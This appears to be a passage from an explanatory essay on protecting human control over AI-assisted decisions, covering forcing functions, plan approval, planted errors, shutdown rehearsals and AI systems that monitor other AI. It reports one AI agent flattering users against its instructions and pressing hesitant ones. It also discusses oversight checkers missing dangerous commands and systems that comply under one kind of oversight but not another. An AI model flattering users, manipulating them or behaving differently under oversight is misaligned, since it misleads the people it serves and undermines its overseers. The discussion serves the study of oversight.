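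When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, forcing reduced how often people chose it from 64% to 48% and raised how often they chose the right one from 8% to 27%. People without AI got 49% of the same meals right, so forcing restored a little under half of the lost accuracy. The three kinds of forcing didn't differ reliably, so the result doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

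Forcing also barely changed overall accuracy, at 57% compared with 56%. These averages imply that when the AI was right, people's accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%, perhaps because they rejected more good suggestions. That drop could be due to chance. If it is real, forcing raises accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time (19q = 5(1 − q), where q is the AI's error rate). With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, forcing would be worthwhile only if a missed error did at least five times as much harm as a rejected good suggestion, which is plausible for drug doses but not for film recommendations.

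People rated the systems with forcing as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. They also liked and trusted these systems slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues didn't ask whether people felt in control. But people who liked or trusted their system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a company that picked its design by customer ratings might well pick a bad one.

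Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Forcing helped people who don't enjoy effortful thinking the least. Nobody seems to have tested it against manipulation in long chatbot conversations.

Answering first might also protect ownership. If the manager writes down what matters most to her in a supplier before she asks the AI system, she can see whether its answer changed her mind. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people record their view first, partly because the record helps anyone who later audits the decisions.

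### Assistants that ask first

An assistant can also ask what the user wants before giving advice. In Zheng, Zheng and colleagues' *Is That Clear?* (2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, for example whether they would install the lock themselves. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement, such as having the lock installed within a week.

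The questions improved responsiveness. People who answered them asked for fewer changes to suit their tastes, felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they spent an average of 55 seconds reading each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others, and they accepted more of the faulty recommendations.

| Share of recommendations accepted unchanged | Without questions | With questions |
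|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty | 39% | 52% |

People who answered questions first accepted more recommendations, both correct and faulty. They were about as good at telling the two apart as people were without the questions (the gap between acceptance rates for correct and faulty recommendations was 24 points with questions and 22 without). Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the recommendations suited them better. But they accepted 60% of the recommendations with a fault in a part the questions had covered, and 43% of those with a fault elsewhere. Someone who had just discussed installation, for example, was apparently less likely to check the installation date.

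Questions about deeper values carry another risk, which is that the AI may give people the wishes it later acts on. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) describes a study in which AI systems drew up portraits of people's values. About 64% of the AI's ratings fell within a point of people's own, and seeing the portraits changed how people understood their values. That change may be useful self-knowledge, or it may be the result of the AI's influence.

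People can also answer questions about their values on a form, without a conversation. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) examined a randomised trial in which people spent four days thinking about their careers, either with an AI agent or by answering nearly the same questions on a form. In the larger of its two studies, people who used the agent ended slightly less committed to their plans and more doubtful than those who used the form, but also more flexible. The agent praised people in half its messages, although its instructions forbade flattery. When people hesitated over a decision, it asked again, and those it pressed most ended with the most doubts. People who already had doubts may have hesitated more, which would have led the agent to press them more. Still, an assistant that asks about values should probably ask once and accept "I don't know".

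### Approving plans instead of steps

A person who can't check every step might still check the plan. Suppose the manager's AI system lists its steps before it starts, and the third is to exclude suppliers with annual sales below $5 million. She can delete that step and keep the good supplier she would otherwise never have heard of. Plan approval restores some responsiveness and understanding, and Claude Code users seem to take it more seriously than permission prompts.

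People can also skim a plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider how changing a key step would affect the result, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

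People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often and those who considered changes accepted it most often, but neither group differed reliably from people who got no questions. After adjusting for people's traits and the tasks, Ghosh and colleagues found that looking for assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than getting no questions. People rated doing both exercises as the most helpful, but the combination had no clear effect on how often they accepted errors. The experiment showed people the draft along with the plan, so it didn't test what happens when people approve a plan before the work begins.

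A good plan doesn't help much if the agent departs from it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest limiting what an agent may do without approval, and having it show all the changes from one unit of work together. Kasneci and Kasneci would let low-risk actions run automatically, require a person to confirm medium-risk ones with the evidence in front of them, and require high-risk ones to be verified through a separate channel. They also think the system that proposes an action should not be able to authorise it. In the supplier report, the manager could approve the plan, let the searches run, and then look at the full list of suppliers the system had dropped.

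### Planting errors

An organisation can find out whether its reviewers catch mistakes by planting some. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Suppose an accounts department puts 20 false payments among 1,000 items, and the clerk finds six. Her catch rate is 30%, enough to reject any claim that she catches nearly everything.

The figure is less informative than it looks:

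- With only 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. If she had found 60 out of 200, the range would be about 24% to 37%.
- If she flagged 300 of the 1,000 items as suspicious, she would be expected to catch six of the 20 by chance. The department needs to count her false alarms as well.
- The planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.
- The result doesn't show whether she was tired, untrained or missing the information she needed.

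The catch rate does help estimate how many real errors got through. If the clerk also found nine real errors, and real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, there were probably about 30 in total (9 / 0.3) and she missed about 21. Because her catch rate is uncertain, the total could plausibly be from 17 to 75. The department must also remove the 14 planted payments she missed before anyone pays them.

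How often errors occur also matters, because people tend to miss rare things. The mammography experiment described earlier worked much like a planted-error test. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists might miss an even larger share of the errors in a clinic where one suggestion in 200 is wrong.

Auditing a sample of cases where the reviewer agreed with the machine can find errors that nobody thought to plant. When both are wrong, there is no disagreement to reveal the error. If an auditor thoroughly checks 300 approved payments chosen at random and finds no errors, the error rate among approved payments is probably below 1% (3 / 300). To show that it was below one in 10,000, she would have to check about 30,000, so audits work better for common errors than for rare disasters.

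These two measures only show whether the intervention condition holds. To restore control, somebody then has to give the clerk fewer payments to review or better information. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could use to judge performance, and that people may learn to score well on the measure instead of reviewing well. A clerk who learns that she has just missed 14 false payments will probably feel less in control, which is a more accurate sense of how much control she has.

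### Practising without the machine

Scheduling some work without AI protects the skills people would need if they stopped using it. In the earlier example, the supplier report took people 40 hours without AI and 16 with it. If the manager's team wrote every tenth report unaided, ten reports would take 184 hours instead of 160, or 15% more time. The team could also run the AI system on the same suppliers afterwards and compare the results, which would also serve as an audit.

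Nobody knows how much practice is enough, and the Polish doctors may have needed more than they got. Practice may matter more for beginners, who still have to learn the skill.

Rehearsing a shutdown tests the organisation rather than the individual. The company could switch off the AI system for a day and see whether people can find the contracts, who still knows how to compare them, and how long the work takes. A one-day rehearsal can make a company look better prepared than it is, because staff can put off difficult cases until the system comes back. A week-long rehearsal reveals more, but it also costs more.

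Sometimes an organisation has to rebuild a fallback it gave up. In 2015, the US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars, partly because of concern about attacks on GPS. It could do this because there were still people who knew the method and could teach it.

### Rights, evaluators and rival suppliers

A citizen can't plant errors in a government's AI system, so she needs other people to have the power to check it. One safeguard is a right to human review. The European rule that restricts fully automated decisions allows some of them, and in many of those cases it gives people the right to have a person step in and to contest the result. This helps people intervene, but only if they use it. If 5% of wrongly rejected people appeal, as Cigna expected, and reviewers correct 80% of those cases, the right fixes 4% of the errors. It would fix more if appeals were easy and reviewers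 judged the case before seeing the machine's decision.

Outside evaluators working inside AI companies could help society understand systems that only their developers can examine. The United States has long stationed government inspectors at nuclear power plants to watch daily operations. But those inspectors work for a regulator that can order a plant to shut down, while the evaluators Anthropic has promised to invite in could only advise the company. Evaluators who can't publish bad news may also reassure the public more than they protect it, and Anthropic has already redacted part of METR's analysis.

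Competition among suppliers makes it easier to stop using any one of them. Customers could leave their phone companies more easily once they could keep their numbers, and AI users would similarly benefit from being able to move their records and instructions to a rival. A company could also use a second supplier for a small share of its work, so that it knows it can switch. But competition offers little protection against a fault that all the products share, as with colonoscopy software.

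### Advisers that answer to the citizen

AI advisers could also help people deal with companies and governments that have their own AI. An adviser that worked for a patient could read a rejection letter, find the relevant clause in her insurance plan and draft an appeal in minutes. That would help patients understand decisions and intervene in them, and far more than 5% of those rejected might then appeal.

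An adviser's loyalty depends partly on who pays. At the end of 2012, Britain stopped financial advisers from taking commission from the companies whose investments they recommended to the public. Customers then had to pay for advice directly, which made it less attractive to people with little money to invest. A similar rule for AI would make it harder for an airline to pay to have an assistant recommend a destination such as Lisbon, but some people might need a public subsidy to afford a loyal AI adviser.

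Removing the seller's money doesn't guarantee that an adviser follows its client's wishes. Buyers would need a way to test this. Sturgeon and colleagues, for example, test whether a model respects a user's unusual values. Even a loyal adviser could come to shape what its client wants, especially if she asks it about everything.

### When AI checks AI

Many of these measures would themselves rely on AI, because there aren't enough people to read everything that machines produce. An obvious objection is that if people can't check one AI system, they may not be able to check a second one that monitors it.

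People already have to control institutions they don't fully understand. Few voters read their government's accounts, but auditors do. Journalists read the auditors' reports, courts can force officials to hand over documents, and voters act on the small part they hear about. No voter understands all of this, yet the process sometimes forces a minister out of office. People can control institutions through other institutions, so in principle they could control AI systems through other AI systems.

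Using more than one checker works well only if the checkers fail in different ways. Anthropic's checker let through about 11% of the dangerous commands in an experiment by the company. If a second checker missed the same share independently, only about 1.2% would get past both (0.11 × 0.11). But if half the commands that fooled the first would fool any similar model, adding a similar model would still let at least 5.5% through. Auditors and journalists have different employers, training and ambitions, while two AI checkers may be copies of the same model.

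People also need a way to test the last checker in the chain. One way is to plant errors, because a person who knows where the errors are doesn't have to be better than the machine at finding them. Mitchell and colleagues propose similar tests for agents, such as asking one to summarise a file that someone has deliberately deleted. However, people can plant only the errors they think of, and Kasneci and Kasneci warn that a system that complies under one kind of oversight may not comply under another. The people who run these tests must also have the power to replace a checker that fails.

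### How the measures compare

Few researchers have measured what these measures do to the feeling of control, so most entries in that column of the table are guesses.

| Measure | Condition it helps | Effect on the feeling | Cost | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first | Intervention, perhaps ownership | Unclear | Time; rejected good advice | Mixed |
| Questions about preferences | Responsiveness, but may weaken intervention | People feel better understood | A few questions | One experiment |
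| Plan approval | Responsiveness, understanding | Probably raises it | Careful reading | Weak |
| Auditing agreements | Intervention, if someone acts on the results | Probably little | Skilled auditors | Sound statistics; little on outcomes |
| Planted errors | Intervention, if someone acts on the results | Probably lowers it | Surveillance; preparation | Good as a measurement |
| Work without AI | Withdrawal, understanding | Probably raises confidence over time | Slower work | Plausible; right amount unknown |
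| Shutdown rehearsal | Withdrawal | May lower it at first | Lost output | Mostly experience elsewhere |
| Right to human review | Intervention | Probably raises it | Staff and delays | Weak where few people appeal |
| Outside evaluators | Understanding | May reassure too much | Access to secrets | Little so far in AI |
| Competing suppliers | Withdrawal | Probably raises it | Duplicate systems | Good for price; weak for shared faults |
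| Citizens' advisers | Understanding, intervention, perhaps ownership | Probably raises it | Fees or subsidies | Little so far |
| AI that checks AI | Intervention | Probably lowers it | Computing; shared faults | One company's experiment |

If a company chose among these methods by asking customers which they liked, it would probably add questions about preferences and skip the planted errors. It could also add settings that do nothing, like the fake ones in the social media experiment.

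The trade-off is hardest when a measure protects people by giving them less to do. Replacing permission prompts with an automated checker seems to make Claude Code's users safer, but it also removes the clicks that may have made them feel in charge. The system could give people another control that works, such as approving the plan or deciding what must never run. It could also show them how much influence they have. The manager's system could rerun its comparison with safety ranked above price and show her which suppliers moved in the ranking. If none did, she would learn that her priorities affected the result less than she thought.

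### When comfort is deception

New York City deactivated most of its pedestrian crossing buttons as computers took over its traffic lights, but it left many of them in place, and people kept pressing them. Officials who knew the buttons no longer worked were letting people believe they did, although the city hadn't installed them to fool anyone and pedestrians lost little by pressing them.

Offering an empty control is deception when the people offering it know that users misunderstand what it does, and encourage the mistake or deliberately leave it uncorrected. The harm depends largely on what users would otherwise have done. Suppose the manager's AI system has a slider marked "supplier safety" that changes nothing. She sets it to maximum, feels reassured, and stops checking the factories' accident records, which had been an effective way to spot unsafe suppliers.

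A comforting illusion of control may sometimes help, as when it keeps a stroke patient practising. That might justify the deception, but it would still be dishonest, and the patient can judge whether the benefit is worth it better than a company that profits from her comfort. Deception may also be unnecessary. Some patients with irritable bowel syndrome have improved on pills that their doctors told them contained no medicine. Similarly, a designer could offer a button and explain that it only pauses the screen to give the user a moment to think.

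Uncertain controls are harder to judge. For example, an instruction to an AI system may work most of the time, but the system's developer may not know exactly how often. Offering this control isn't deceptive if the developer discloses that uncertainty and publishes its test results, but it would be deceptive to call the control a guarantee.

A control can also work exactly as its user expects and still be used to deceive other people. In a review system with an "approve" button, nothing the reviewer rejects goes through. But a company misleads its customers if it tells them that a person checks every decision when it knows that its reviewers catch only one error in seven.
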